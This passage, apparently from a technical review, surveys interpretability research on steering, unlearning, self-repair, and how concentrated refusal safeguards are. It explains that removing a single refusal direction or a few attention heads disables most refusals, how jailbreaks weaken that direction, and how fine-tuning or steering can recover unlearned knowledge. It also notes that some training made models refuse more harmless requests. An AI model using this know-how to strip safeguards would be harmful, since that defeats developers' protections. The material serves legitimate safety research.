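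A restricted update can therefore remove knowledge more selectively than a broad one without being easier to reverse. However, the forgetting was far from complete, and it was much weaker with twice as many people, where the score in Qwen2.5-VL fell only from 89 to 73. Ko and colleagues also caution that facts from tidy, recently learned profiles may be easier to locate than facts that appeared many times in a model's training data from the web.

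The layers Ko and colleagues chose barely depended on whom the model was to forget. They traced five separate groups of people and found the same seven layers for four groups and six of those seven for the fifth. This result can be consistent with the widely varying boundaries in *TULIP* because the two studies measure different things. Ko and colleagues traced where the model retrieves facts at the image tokens, while *TULIP* locates the point at which an answer is ready at the end of the prompt. A model could look up many facts in the same few layers and still finish its answers at different depths.

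## Steering at one layer and how later layers compensate

Steering does not change a model's weights, so researchers can try many layers and strengths without retraining it, and later layers process their inputs the same way as before. This makes steering a good way to test whether later layers undo a change made at one layer.

### Making a steering vector

A *steering vector* is usually a difference of averages. The researcher runs the model on two sets of texts that differ in one respect, such as honest and dishonest answers, and averages the activations at one layer over each set. Then

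v = (average for the first set) − (average for the second set)

When the model processes a new text, the researcher adds a multiple of v to the residual stream at that layer:

h' = h + αv

If the averages are (3, 1) for honest answers and (1, 1) for dishonest ones, v is (2, 0). With α = 1.5, an activation of (1, 2) becomes (4, 2).

The direction can also come from a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of relatively few directions from a long list. These directions are called features, and many of them respond to a recognisable concept, such as cooking terms.

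Researchers often steer at the layer where a probe reads the property best, even though that layer may not be a good place to change it. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for small add-on networks that repair the damage from typing errors. Placing them at the early layers identified by diagnostic tests did net harm because the change disturbed every later layer. The paper recommends the deepest layers instead. However, if a steering vector is added very late, few layers remain to turn it into different behaviour.

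The effect of a given strength α depends on the lengths of v and h. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, scaled their vectors to length 1 and tried values of α up to 10. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, scaled each change to the activation's length, so that α = 0.5 meant a change half as long as the activation. For an activation of length 100, α = 10 in the first study is a 10% change, while α = 0.5 in the second is a 50% change. A change that is too small has no visible effect, and one that is too large makes the model write nonsense. The useful range also differs between features, so McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, set the strength separately for each one.

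### Correcting missed medical hazards

Basu and colleagues tested whether changing a model's activations could correct its mistakes in medical triage. Physicians wrote 200 of the 400 patient messages they used, including 132 that described hazards such as anaphylaxis or a dangerous drug interaction. The other 200 were real messages from a US public health insurance programme, and 12 of them described hazards. A program searched each model's response for phrases like "call 911" or "urgent care" to decide whether the model had detected the hazard. By this count, Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the 144 hazards and Steerling-8B detected 51.

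Qwen's activations separated hazards from harmless messages much better than its answers did. A linear probe at layer 23 scored a randomly chosen hazard above a randomly chosen harmless message 98.2% of the time, while Qwen's answers detected 45% of hazards. Basu and colleagues subtracted the second figure from the first and called the result a 53-point gap between knowledge and action.

The gap is probably smaller than that. The two percentages measure different things, and a more lenient list of phrases raised Qwen's detection rate to 73%. The probe also scored 96.4% at the first layer, where the model has done little processing, so the probe may have relied mostly on vocabulary and style. Knowing only which half of the dataset a message came from would be enough to score about 83%, because the physicians wrote nearly all the hazards.

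They tried four ways of correcting the missed hazards:

1. Steerling-8B is a concept bottleneck model, which routes its computation through named concepts, 33,732 of them here. For each message, they set the 20 concepts most associated with its type of hazard to fixed values.
2. In Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder at layer 14 and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. They held the top 20 at their average level in detected hazards, or at twice that level.
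3. They used the logit lens to find the layer where detected and missed hazards differed most, which was layer 22. There they added the normalised difference between the average activations for detected and missed hazards.
4. They added a vector made in the same way at layer 23, where the probe was most accurate.

The table gives the results. The Steerling figures cover only the messages written by physicians.

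| Change | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: autoencoder features at layer 14 | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: vector at layer 22, α = 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen: vector at layer 22, α = 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: vector at layer 23, α = 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
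| Qwen: vector at layer 23, α = 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, α = 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, α = 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

Changing the concepts in Steerling did no better than chance. The best fixed value was zero, which turns the hazard concepts off, but turning off random concepts had about the same effect. Basu and colleagues explain that the concepts contribute almost nothing to the model's computation, since 99.92% of their activations were below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The steered concepts were also almost equally active in detected and missed hazards, at 0.053 and 0.051. Even so, 42 of 132 answers changed, which is a little odd. Some might have changed without steering, because the baseline answers involved random sampling.

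The strongest steering at layer 23 corrected 24% of the missed hazards. Stronger steering might have corrected more, because the net gain was still rising, from 0 at α = 1 to 10 at α = 5 and 15 at α = 10. But the 24% may also overstate the effect. Basu and colleagues computed the vector from the same hazards they tested it on, and the counts don't show whether steering also made the model flag harmless messages. With the lenient phrase list, Qwen had missed only 39 hazards before steering, so some of the corrections may have only reworded an existing warning.

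### The explanation from the residual stream

Steering the sparse autoencoder's hazard features changed no outcomes, and neither did steering a random set of its features. Basu and colleagues conclude that later layers compensated for the change, reasoning that the residual stream lets information bypass any one layer. They inferred this from the lack of effect and didn't measure what happened in the later layers.

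The bypass argument works better for removing a layer's output than for steering. If somebody disables layer 14, information from earlier layers can still flow past it. A steering vector changes the stream itself, and the skip connection then carries the change forward. With F for the next layer, x for the original vector and v for the change, the stream after that layer is

x + v + F(x + v)

The next layer cancels the change completely only if F(x + v) = F(x) − v, that is, if it adds −v to its usual output. Several later layers could also cancel it together.

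A complete lack of effect could have simpler explanations than compensation by later layers. Holding a feature at its average level changes little if the feature was already near that level, so the change may have been too small. A bug could also have kept the change from reaching the model. This is plausible because passing the stream through an autoencoder usually alters it slightly, even when no feature is changed. Measuring the difference between the steered and unsteered streams after each layer would distinguish these explanations. If later layers compensate, the difference should start large and shrink.

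### Self-repair

Later components partly cancel some changes, an effect researchers call *self-repair*, though most of the evidence comes from removing components, not adding vectors. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using about 1,200 CounterFact prompts. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output from other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the model's original answer.

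In some cases a later attention layer contributed more than before. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that regrows its heads. Late MLP layers, which often lower the leading token's score, also lowered it less. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. Dropout, which disables random components during training, can't explain this compensation because the model was trained without it.

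Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair after removing single attention heads, across several model families and on ordinary text. They defined it as

self-repair = (change in the right token's score) − (change in the head's own contribution)

If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts. For some prompts, removing the head raised the score.

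Possibly 30% of this repair came from the normalisation step before the output, which divides the stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the remaining components count for more. Suppose the components together contribute 20 to the right token, with 5 of that coming from one head, and the divisor is 10, for a score of 2. Without that head, the score would be 15/10 = 1.5 if the divisor stayed the same, but if the divisor falls to 9, the score is about 1.67. The smaller divisor recovers a third of the loss without any change in later heads or neurons.

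*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that other apparent repair may come from opposition that was already present before the ablation. Suppose one component adds 10 to an answer's score and a later one always subtracts 70% of whatever the first adds. Removing the first component lowers the score by only 3, because the later component's subtraction disappears too. The same opposition would weaken steering, since a push worth 10 would raise the score by only 3, but doubling the push would still double the effect.

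*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the evidence closest to steering. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, layers tended to write vectors that partly opposed those from the layer just before, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the researchers doubled the earlier layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer sometimes wrote a vector in the same direction as the missing one.

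Among the main directions in a layer's output, the next layer almost completely cancelled pushes along some and strengthened pushes along others by about half. Patrawala and colleagues suggest steering along directions that the next layer doesn't oppose, but they haven't tested this.

The corrections were strongest in the first two-thirds of each model. That fits the pattern in Qwen, where changes at layer 14 of 28 had no effect and changes at layers 22 and 23 had some. But for compensation to cancel the steering completely, the random features would also have had to lie almost entirely along reversed directions. Changes in middle layers also don't usually vanish. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Qwen3 and found that removing selected middle-layer components changed later computation more than removing components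 elsewhere. Compensation could therefore have weakened the steering at layer 14, but it probably doesn't explain the complete lack of effect.

### Recovering in mid-answer

Models sometimes visibly recover from steering. McKenzie and colleagues asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them at every token towards a feature unrelated to the question. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then gave a mostly relevant explanation.

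Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its steered responses, and the new attempt was better in about half of those, or 3.8% of the total. The rate was below 1% in the four smaller models. No model restarted in 7,892 trials without steering. These figures count only recoveries that the model stated explicitly, so unstated ones could be more common.

Reading off-topic text is enough to make the model restart, so it doesn't need to detect the steering inside its activations. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to an unsteered copy of the model, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model. Continued steering also made the corrections worse. About 50% succeeded under steering, compared with about 95% for the unsteered copy.

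The improvement after a restart is harder to explain. In a separate test, the researchers scored the relevance of the steered model's continuations. The average score was 8.7 with no opening text, 30.4 after a relevant opening of matched length, and 54.5 for the text that followed a natural correction. Relevant text accounted for roughly half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction or from something in the activations. Disabling 26 features associated with self-correction reduced restarts by 25%, while disabling random features did not reduce recoveries.

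### Steering that works, and steering at several layers

The same experiments show that steering at a single layer can have a large effect. Without steering, the models' answers averaged between 88 and 92 out of 100. With steering at layer 33 of 80, Llama-3.3-70B's first attempts averaged 26. McKenzie and colleagues chose the steering strengths to produce scores around 30, so the exact score isn't a finding, but the more than 40 later layers did not cancel the effect. Changing a single direction can also alter whether a model refuses requests.

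The low success rate in the triage study may reflect a poor steering direction at least as much as compensation by later layers. Steering a model off its subject is easier than correcting a medical judgement. Strong steering in many directions would ruin an explanation of probability, but correcting a missed hazard requires a direction that leads the model to the right conclusion for that patient.

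Xiang and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B invented facts about authors, then made the models unlearn 1% of the authors by training them to answer that they didn't know. To find a steering direction without using the forgotten facts, they made another copy of each model unlearn different authors and recorded how this shifted the activations at each layer. Subtracting that shift from the first unlearned model's activations at three consecutive layers recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. Random vectors recovered much less. A vector made from English questions also helped recover knowledge in other languages.

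Xiang and colleagues tuned the strength and the number of layers on the forgotten questions, so these figures are closer to the most an attacker could recover than to a typical result. The changes were also large, with α at 0.5 for English and Chinese and 0.8 for the other languages. Still, Qwen2.5-7B is the same size as the triage model and from the same series, and its later layers didn't cancel a large change in a suitable direction.

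*Nullify* uses steering to suppress facts. Zhai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nullify*, applied it at ten layers, between layers 8 and 19, of a Llama 2 model that had learned about invented authors. At each layer, they averaged the activations for questions followed by the true answer and for the same questions followed by "I don't know". The difference r points from not knowing to answering. They then solved for a matrix M such that, with h for the activation at the last token of the prompt,

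- Mh is close to zero if the question concerns something to keep
- Mh is close to r if the question concerns something to forget

The method adds αMh to the residual stream at every token of the prompt, with α = −2, which pushes forgotten questions towards "I don't know". To protect other questions, M ignores the directions they use most, much as AlphaEdit protects old keys. With this restriction, the score for retained ability stayed at its level before unlearning, 0.62, whereas without it the score fell to 0.36 even at the gentlest strength tested.

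After Zhai and colleagues used steering to suppress knowledge of 5% of the authors, the model was hard to distinguish from one that had never learned about them (p = 0.96). But on plain questions, the model still gave the exact answer 25.3% of the time, compared with 8.5% for a model retrained without those authors. The weights still contain the facts, as the researchers acknowledge, so anyone who can switch off the steering can recover them.

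Spreading a push over several layers should help if later layers keep cancelling it. Suppose each layer cancels half of any push it receives. A push of 6 at one layer falls to about 0.19 after five more layers, while a push of 1 at each of the six layers leaves about 1.97. If later layers cancel nothing, both methods leave a push of 6, so spreading doesn't help. The main results for multilingual unlearning and Nullify each use a fixed number of layers, so they don't show how much the extra layers contributed.

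### Routes around the steered layer

Whether a single-layer change lasts probably depends mainly on whether the same information can reach the output by another route. All the information at one token position passes through that position's residual stream, but other positions have their own streams. In the triage study, the vectors at layers 22 and 23 changed only the last token's stream, so attention heads in the few remaining layers could still read the patient's message from the earlier tokens.

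The contribution from those heads can outweigh weak steering. Stronger steering can override it, as an edit overrides a fact, while leaving the other route in place. That would explain why only the higher steering strengths gave a net gain.

Models use such alternative routes to recover from damaged input. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) found that a small ten-layer model could recover from corrupted tokens by using clean ones. Disabling half or all of the eight attention heads in one layer left its accuracy close to normal on average, so recovery didn't depend on any one layer's heads. In Llama-3.3-70B's restarts, the alternative route ran through the model's own output, since later tokens can attend to both the question and the off-topic text already written.

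A steering signal can also spread along several routes. *Steering Awareness* (2025) measured how often a model detected an injected vector. Disabling the five most important heads at any one later layer changed the detection rate by less than 3%. With each layer, the vector's effect also aligned more closely with the direction used for detection, whereas general compensation by later layers would have made the effect fade. A single-layer change can therefore last if it reaches the output through several components and no unedited source of the old information outweighs it.

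Basu and colleagues could test this in the triage model by stopping later heads from attending to the patient's message and then steering again. They also suggest using the probe to flag likely mistakes for a human to review. This avoids the problem because the probe only has to read the activations, so it doesn't matter how many other routes lead to the model's answer.

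## Refusal that depends on a few components

Concentration can help a developer remove dangerous knowledge, but it also makes a safeguard easier to disable. Chat models learn during safety training to refuse harmful requests. In many of them, disabling a few attention heads or a single direction in the residual stream (the *refusal direction*) removes most refusals. Recent work tries to measure how concentrated refusal is and to spread it over more of the model.

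### Why refusal becomes concentrated

The wording of the training data may be part of the cause. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) linked the concentration in an OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters to refusals that begin with the same words, such as "I'm sorry". To make a token more likely, a training step pushes the model's final vector towards that token's entry in the output matrix. If every refusal starts with the same token, every harmful request produces nearly the same push. The model can then learn to represent refusal along nearly a single direction.

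Labunets measured this concentration with the *stable rank*. Stack the changes in activation for many harmful requests as the rows of a matrix. Its singular values s₁, s₂ and so on give the strength of the changes along separate directions, with the largest first, and

stable rank = (s₁² + s₂² + …) / s₁²

Strengths of 3, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 11/9, or about 1.2, while three equal strengths give 3. For a matrix that records only the first token of each refusal, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of the most common token. It is 1 if all refusals start with the same token and 5 if they are split evenly among five first tokens.

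Varying the openings may therefore be an easy remedy. In Labunets's experiments, more varied openings were associated with a higher stable rank and with refusals that were harder to remove through one direction. This evidence comes from a single small model.

### Dropping heads at random

Chao Huang and colleagues tried a more direct remedy in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*. During safety training on harmful requests, they switched off each attention head in every layer with probability 0.5, and doubled the outputs of the remaining heads to keep the average total the same. This favours refusals that any of several heads can produce, because a refusal that depends on one head fails in about half of the training steps, and the loss penalises each failure. If any one of ten heads is enough, all ten are off in only 1 step out of 1,024.

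The researchers trained each model on 256 harmful instructions paired with its own responses. To preserve its general behaviour, they also trained it on ordinary instructions paired with its own answers, without dropping any heads. All heads work normally after training.

They tested four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters against four kinds of *jailbreak* (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals). The table gives percentages before and after the training. For harmful answers, it shows the lowest and highest figures across the four kinds. The last column covers harmless requests from a test designed to provoke needless refusals.

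| Model | Harmful answers | MMLU (general knowledge) | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 38–100 before, 0–0.7 after | 46.4 before, 45.6 after | 79.1 before, 81.1 after |
| Llama 3 | 74–100 before, 0–1.3 after | 65.0 before, 63.8 after | 62.6 before, 60.2 after |
| Qwen | 81–100 before, 0–2 after | 54.2 before, 53.2 after | 54.3 before, 54.2 after |
| Qwen2 | 75–100 before, 0.7–21 after | 69.9 before, 70.0 after | 14.5 before, 13.3 after |

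The loss of general ability was small. Across seven benchmarks, the largest drop was 2.5 points, for Llama 2 on science questions. But the result depends on the dropout rate, since rates of 0.1 and 0.3 could cause overfitting and a notable loss of ability.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from dropout. Huang and colleagues compared the retrained models with the originals, which had neither dropout nor the extra refusal training, and that training may help by itself. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) tested another form of extra refusal training, without head dropout, against six kinds of jailbreak. This training reduced the average rate of harmful answers from 14.2% to 2.2% in Llama 2 and from 10.9% to 2.2% in Llama 3, but barely helped Gemma 2 9B.

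Disabling heads in the retrained models gives better evidence for dropout. As more heads were disabled, harmful answers rose much more gradually than in the original models, which suggests that other heads could now support refusal.

### Certifying what refusal depends on

A low rate of harmful answers doesn't show how many components a safeguard depends on. Researchers have to intervene inside the model to measure that, and an estimate from a limited set of prompts can be wrong. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces tests called *certificates*. A certificate is a rule for deciding, as results come in, when there is enough evidence to assert a claim about a model's internal mechanism. The tester can stop at any time, and the probability of ever asserting a false claim is guaranteed to be at most 5%.

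For refusal, the strictest claim was that a list of candidate directions contains at least one whose removal leaves the model refusing fewer than 10% of harmful requests. The researchers registered each claim and its predicted cost before testing it on randomly drawn requests.

The cost depends on how far the true rate is from the threshold. Let μ be the true share of requests that the model fails to refuse without the direction, and let τ be the threshold. The information from each query is

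d = μ ln(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − τ))

and a test with a 5% error limit needs at least ln(20)/d queries on average. With μ = 0.998 and τ = 0.9, d is about 0.095 and the minimum is about 31 queries. With μ = 0.92, the minimum rises to more than 1,200. Real tests need more queries than this, because the tester doesn't know μ or which candidate is best.

He and colleagues certified the 90% claim with 120 to 200 queries in each of five models: four versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 7.6 billion parameters, and a Granite 3.1 model. The models normally refused between 65% and 91% of 572 harmful requests. Without the certified direction, they refused at most 1.4%, so in these models the direction is a bottleneck for refusal in the strict sense.

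Those query counts exclude the candidate search and pilot tests, which took roughly 4,000 to 5,900 responses per model. The scoring was also crude, since a response counted as a refusal only if its first 12 tokens contained a stock phrase such as "I cannot". Nonsense and refusals that came later in the answer were therefore counted as non-refusals. The certificates show that the usual refusals depend on one direction, but not that the model gives useful harmful answers without it.

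The same study shows why a model's behaviour is a poor guide to how few components it depends on. Three Qwen2.5 models recalled the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy. The researchers copied the outputs of a few attention heads from a prompt about one country into a prompt about another, then checked whether the model now preferred the first country's capital. In the model with 1.5 billion parameters, copying two heads was enough to switch the answer more than 90% of the time. The models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters needed three. Two models with the same refusal rate could likewise depend on different numbers of components.

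One working example is enough to certify that a few heads suffice. Certifying that no smaller set would do takes many more queries, because the tester must rule out every smaller set. At the 90% threshold, ruling out all single heads in a model took roughly 1,000 queries, and ruling out all pairs took between 110,000 and 330,000.

### Several directions without redundancy

Other studies have found that refusal involves more than one direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found sets of up to five perpendicular directions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. Each direction in a set controlled refusal, and so did every mixture of them with positive weights.

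Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because later layers may use one when computing the other. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore used a stricter test of independence, in which disabling one direction must not change how strongly the activations express the other. They found several directions that passed, though the effect on refusal tended to shrink with each additional direction.

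Different kinds of refusal also have different directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 sets of requests that models should decline or tend to decline, including harmful, incomplete and impossible ones. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for these sets typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were close to perpendicular. But in each of three models, steering along almost any of these directions increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model worded its refusals. A direction taken from requests that treated the model as a person led it to stress that it isn't human, while safety directions led it to mention harm or illegality.

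*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports a similar effect in the same Gemma model. On questions about the model itself, steering along the direction for harmful content raised the frequency of content-safety words from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. The model still refused, but with different wording.

These findings are compatible with a shared mechanism for the decision to refuse. Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break the directions into smaller features, and found that all kinds of refusal share a core set of features, while many other features are specific to a style or subject. *Minionese* (2026) tested three models in several languages and found that the main refusal direction carries over from English to other languages. It concluded that refusal across languages is "effectively one-dimensional".

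Having several refusal directions protects a safeguard only if the others can take over when one fails, and in ordinary models they seem unable to. Coalson and Hong found that losing one direction was enough to defeat refusal in four models, even though other studies had found several such directions. They call such a safeguard *fail-open*, because a partial failure leads the model to comply. This resembles the earlier example of a function that needs all three of its sites.

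Their remedy aims for a *fail-closed* safeguard, which still refuses after a partial failure. In each of ten training rounds, the model has to refuse harmful requests with all the refusal directions identified so far disabled, while keeping its answers to ordinary requests close to the original ones. In Llama 3 8B, disabling all ten directions after training raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to only 1%. The researchers also trained a variant in which each round disabled only the latest direction, so the model could keep relying on earlier ones. Disabling all ten directions in that variant raised the rate to 97%.

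Both versions had learned five directions that could noticeably increase refusal when added to the activations. Counting such directions would have made the two safeguards look equally robust. The measures of concentration in these studies capture different things:

| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Stable rank (Labunets) | How evenly refusals spread over directions in the activations |
| Number of directions that control refusal (Wollschläger and colleagues) | How many ways there are to influence refusal |
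| Similarity between directions (Joad and colleagues) | How differently the model represents different kinds of refusal |
| Certified dependence on one direction (He and colleagues) | Whether a single failure is enough |
| Harmful answers as heads or directions fail (Huang and colleagues, Coalson and Hong) | Whether other components can take over |

Tests that disable components are the most useful for judging a safeguard, because a model can score well on the first three measures and still have no backup.

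Even the result for ten directions doesn't mean that Llama 3 had ten working copies of refusal, because five of the ten were barely active on harmful requests. Removing a different direction, identified only after training, also raised harmful answers to 17%. That is far below the 93% for the original model, but it shows that losing a single direction could still weaken refusal after training.

Across five models and six kinds of jailbreak, the fail-closed training reduced the average rate of harmful answers from 28.4% to 1.6%. The best competing defence reached 2.1%, so the fail-closed training was not clearly better. Average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by about half a point. However, the models became somewhat too cautious, answering 80% of harmless requests that sound alarming, down from 92% before training.

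### Easier to verify and easier to lose

A concentrated safeguard is easier to check than a spread-out one. After fine-tuning a model, the developer can test whether the known direction still controls refusal, which might take a few hundred queries. To certify that a spread-out safeguard has no weak point, the developer would have to show that it survives the loss of any small set of components. A model with 1,000 attention heads has 499,500 pairs of heads and more than 166 million sets of three. Directions form a continuum, so the developer can test only a finite number of them.

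A known refusal direction might also help with monitoring. Coalson and Hong found that all six kinds of jailbreak reduced activation along this direction, by as much as 83%. A monitor could look for requests that the model represents as harmful but that produce an unusually weak refusal signal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* cites evidence that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, so a monitor may be able to compare the two, but it would need testing against prompts designed to fool it.

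These advantages depend on who holds the weights. If the developer runs the model and outsiders can only send prompts, the developer can keep checking the safeguard and add other defences around it. Even then, jailbreaks can exploit refusal's dependence on a few components, so spreading refusal across more of them is worth a small loss of ability. But if others hold the weights, they can remove any monitor and try changes to the model for as long as they like.

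Redundancy makes an attacker's task harder without making the safeguard secure. *Fool's Gold* (2026) reviews defences that make refusal harder to locate or remove, including some that spread it across many token positions. Based on the evaluations it reviews, it finds that existing defences weaken when attackers vary their methods, and that fine-tuning is the main threat. Certifying that refusal survives the loss of particular heads or directions gives little assurance against fine-tuning, which can change all the weights at once. A developer who plans to release a model's weights therefore has a strong reason to remove the dangerous knowledge itself, since a model without it has less need to refuse.

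## Training a model to keep knowledge in removable parts

Editing and unlearning usually begin with a finished model, so people have to find the relevant components or work without knowing which they are. A developer who controls the original training can instead reserve some weights for a subject, train the model so that knowledge of that subject goes mainly into those weights, and then delete them.

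The usual baseline is *data filtering*, which removes text on the subject from the training data. A model that was never trained on the text has no hidden copy for an attacker to recover. But filtering needs accurate labels, which are hard to get for billions of documents. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, cite a classifier that catches 98% of hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Using it would remove more than 8% of the training data. With filtering, a developer who wants several versions of a model with different knowledge also has to train each one separately.

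### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, the model predicts some text, and a *loss* measures how bad the prediction was. *Backpropagation* works backwards through the network to compute how each weight affected the loss, and the optimizer adjusts the weights to reduce it. Any training example can change any weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to control which examples change which weights.

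For a value v inside the network, backpropagation adds up the effects of v on the loss through every later value u that depends on it directly:

∂L/∂v = sum over u of (∂L/∂u)(∂u/∂v)

Gradient routing multiplies each term by a number α, which the developer can set differently for each example:

routed ∂L/∂v = sum over u of α × (routed ∂L/∂u)(∂u/∂v)

Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary backpropagation, and setting an α to 0 blocks the gradient along that path. The masks apply only during the backward pass, so every prediction still uses the whole model.

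To remove a subject, Cloud and colleagues used three steps:

1. Add extra neurons to chosen layers.
2. Train the model from scratch. On selected words in text about the subject, lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, so that the extra neurons do most of the learning.
3. Delete the extra neurons, then fine-tune briefly on other text to repair the damage.

The researchers first tried gradient routing on a 28-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. They wanted to remove what the model learned from stories that mention forests or trees, which made up about a fifth of the data. When every such story was labeled, filtering them out of the training data made that knowledge hardest to restore by retraining. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of it than filtering did, even after the researchers retrained the model on 64 forest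 stories. But gradient routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text they routed.

A larger test gave a more mixed result. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the immediate damage was not specific to biology. A difference appeared only after the researchers fine-tuned the model on web text and then retrained it briefly on two biology papers. The loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology, compared with 0.03 on web text. Excluding the 20 routed words barely changed the biology figure, so the model had lost more than those words.

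### Absorption

Gradient routing can beat filtering when both use the same incomplete labels. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to *absorption*, in which knowledge from unlabelled text on a subject tends to end up in the part of the model assigned to that subject. They suggest that training on the labelled text first creates useful features in that part. Those features then help to predict unlabelled text on the same subject, which leaves less error for the rest of the model to learn from.

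For example, suppose a model's score for a correct answer is a + b. The developer will delete weight a and keep weight b. Both weights start at 0, and the score should be 1. Each training step changes the weights in proportion to the remaining error, 1 − a − b. Labelled examples change only a, while unlabelled examples change both.

If a share q of the examples have labels, a receives every update and b receives a share 1 − q of them. Learning stops when a + b = 1, so

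a = 1/(2 − q)

b = (1 − q)/(2 − q)

When half the labels are missing, *b* ends at 1/3, and deleting *a* removes two-thirds of the score. When a tenth are missing, *b* ends at only 0.09. Filtering would discard the labelled examples, but the unlabelled ones would still train the model until its score reached 1, so filtering would not lower the final score.

This requires a to be active when the model predicts unlabelled text. Without a, the error would be 1 − b, and b would rise to 1. Cloud and colleagues saw this failure in DEMix, an older method that gives each kind of text its own MLP layers and uses only one set at a time. When labels were incomplete, DEMix didn't remove the forest stories.

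Absorption can also extend to related words. In another experiment, the researchers routed only the word "California". Before training, they chose a single entry of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18 to receive the word's gradients. After training, the words most closely aligned with that entry included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". Adding a number to the entry steered the model towards writing about California.

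### SGTM

Shilov and colleagues developed a version called SGTM (Selective GradienT Masking). In every layer of their main model, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for the subject to be removed. They divided the training text into three groups.

| Training text | Weights that help predict it | Weights it updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the subject | All | Reserved weights only |
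| Unlabelled | All | All |
| Labelled as other material | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |

For the first group, the training program computes all the gradients, then sets the gradients of the unreserved weights to zero before the optimizer uses them. The earlier method blocked gradients on their way through the activations, which also changed what the remaining weights learned. For the third group, the program sets the reserved weights to zero while the model makes its prediction, which trains the rest of the model to work without them. At the end, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

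The main test used a 254-million-parameter model and 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. About 3.7% of the tokens came from articles that Wikipedia's classifier labels as biology. These labels miss some biology, because articles on medicine or chemistry can contain a good deal of it. The researchers therefore compared SGTM with a weak filter that removed only the biology articles and a strict filter that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

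Losses are hard to interpret, so they calculated how much less compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A figure of 38% means an ordinary model would need 38% less compute.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5–6% |

The negative figures are gains. Both filters freed compute for more general text, so those models were better at it than the ordinary one. SGTM's penalty on general knowledge was small (the paper gives both 5% and 6%), but its penalty on related subjects was much larger than the weak filter's. At any given level of performance on other subjects, SGTM still left the model worse at biology than either filter did, so it is the better choice for a developer who cares most about removal. But choosing the weights in advance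 doesn't separate biology from medicine when the two share knowledge.

The removal was also hard to reverse. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the ordinary model did. This took only 13 million biology tokens after RMU, which disrupts activations at one layer of a finished model. It took 85 million with the weak filter and 92 million with either SGTM or the strict filter. The original training data contained about 137 million biology tokens, so an attacker would need a large fraction of that amount to restore the knowledge SGTM removed.

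Part of SGTM's resistance came from its slightly worse general performance. Compared with filtered models of equal general ability, its resistance lasted about as long as the weak filter's. Its biology loss also fell faster than the weak filter's at first, which suggests that SGTM removed some of the knowledge only shallowly.

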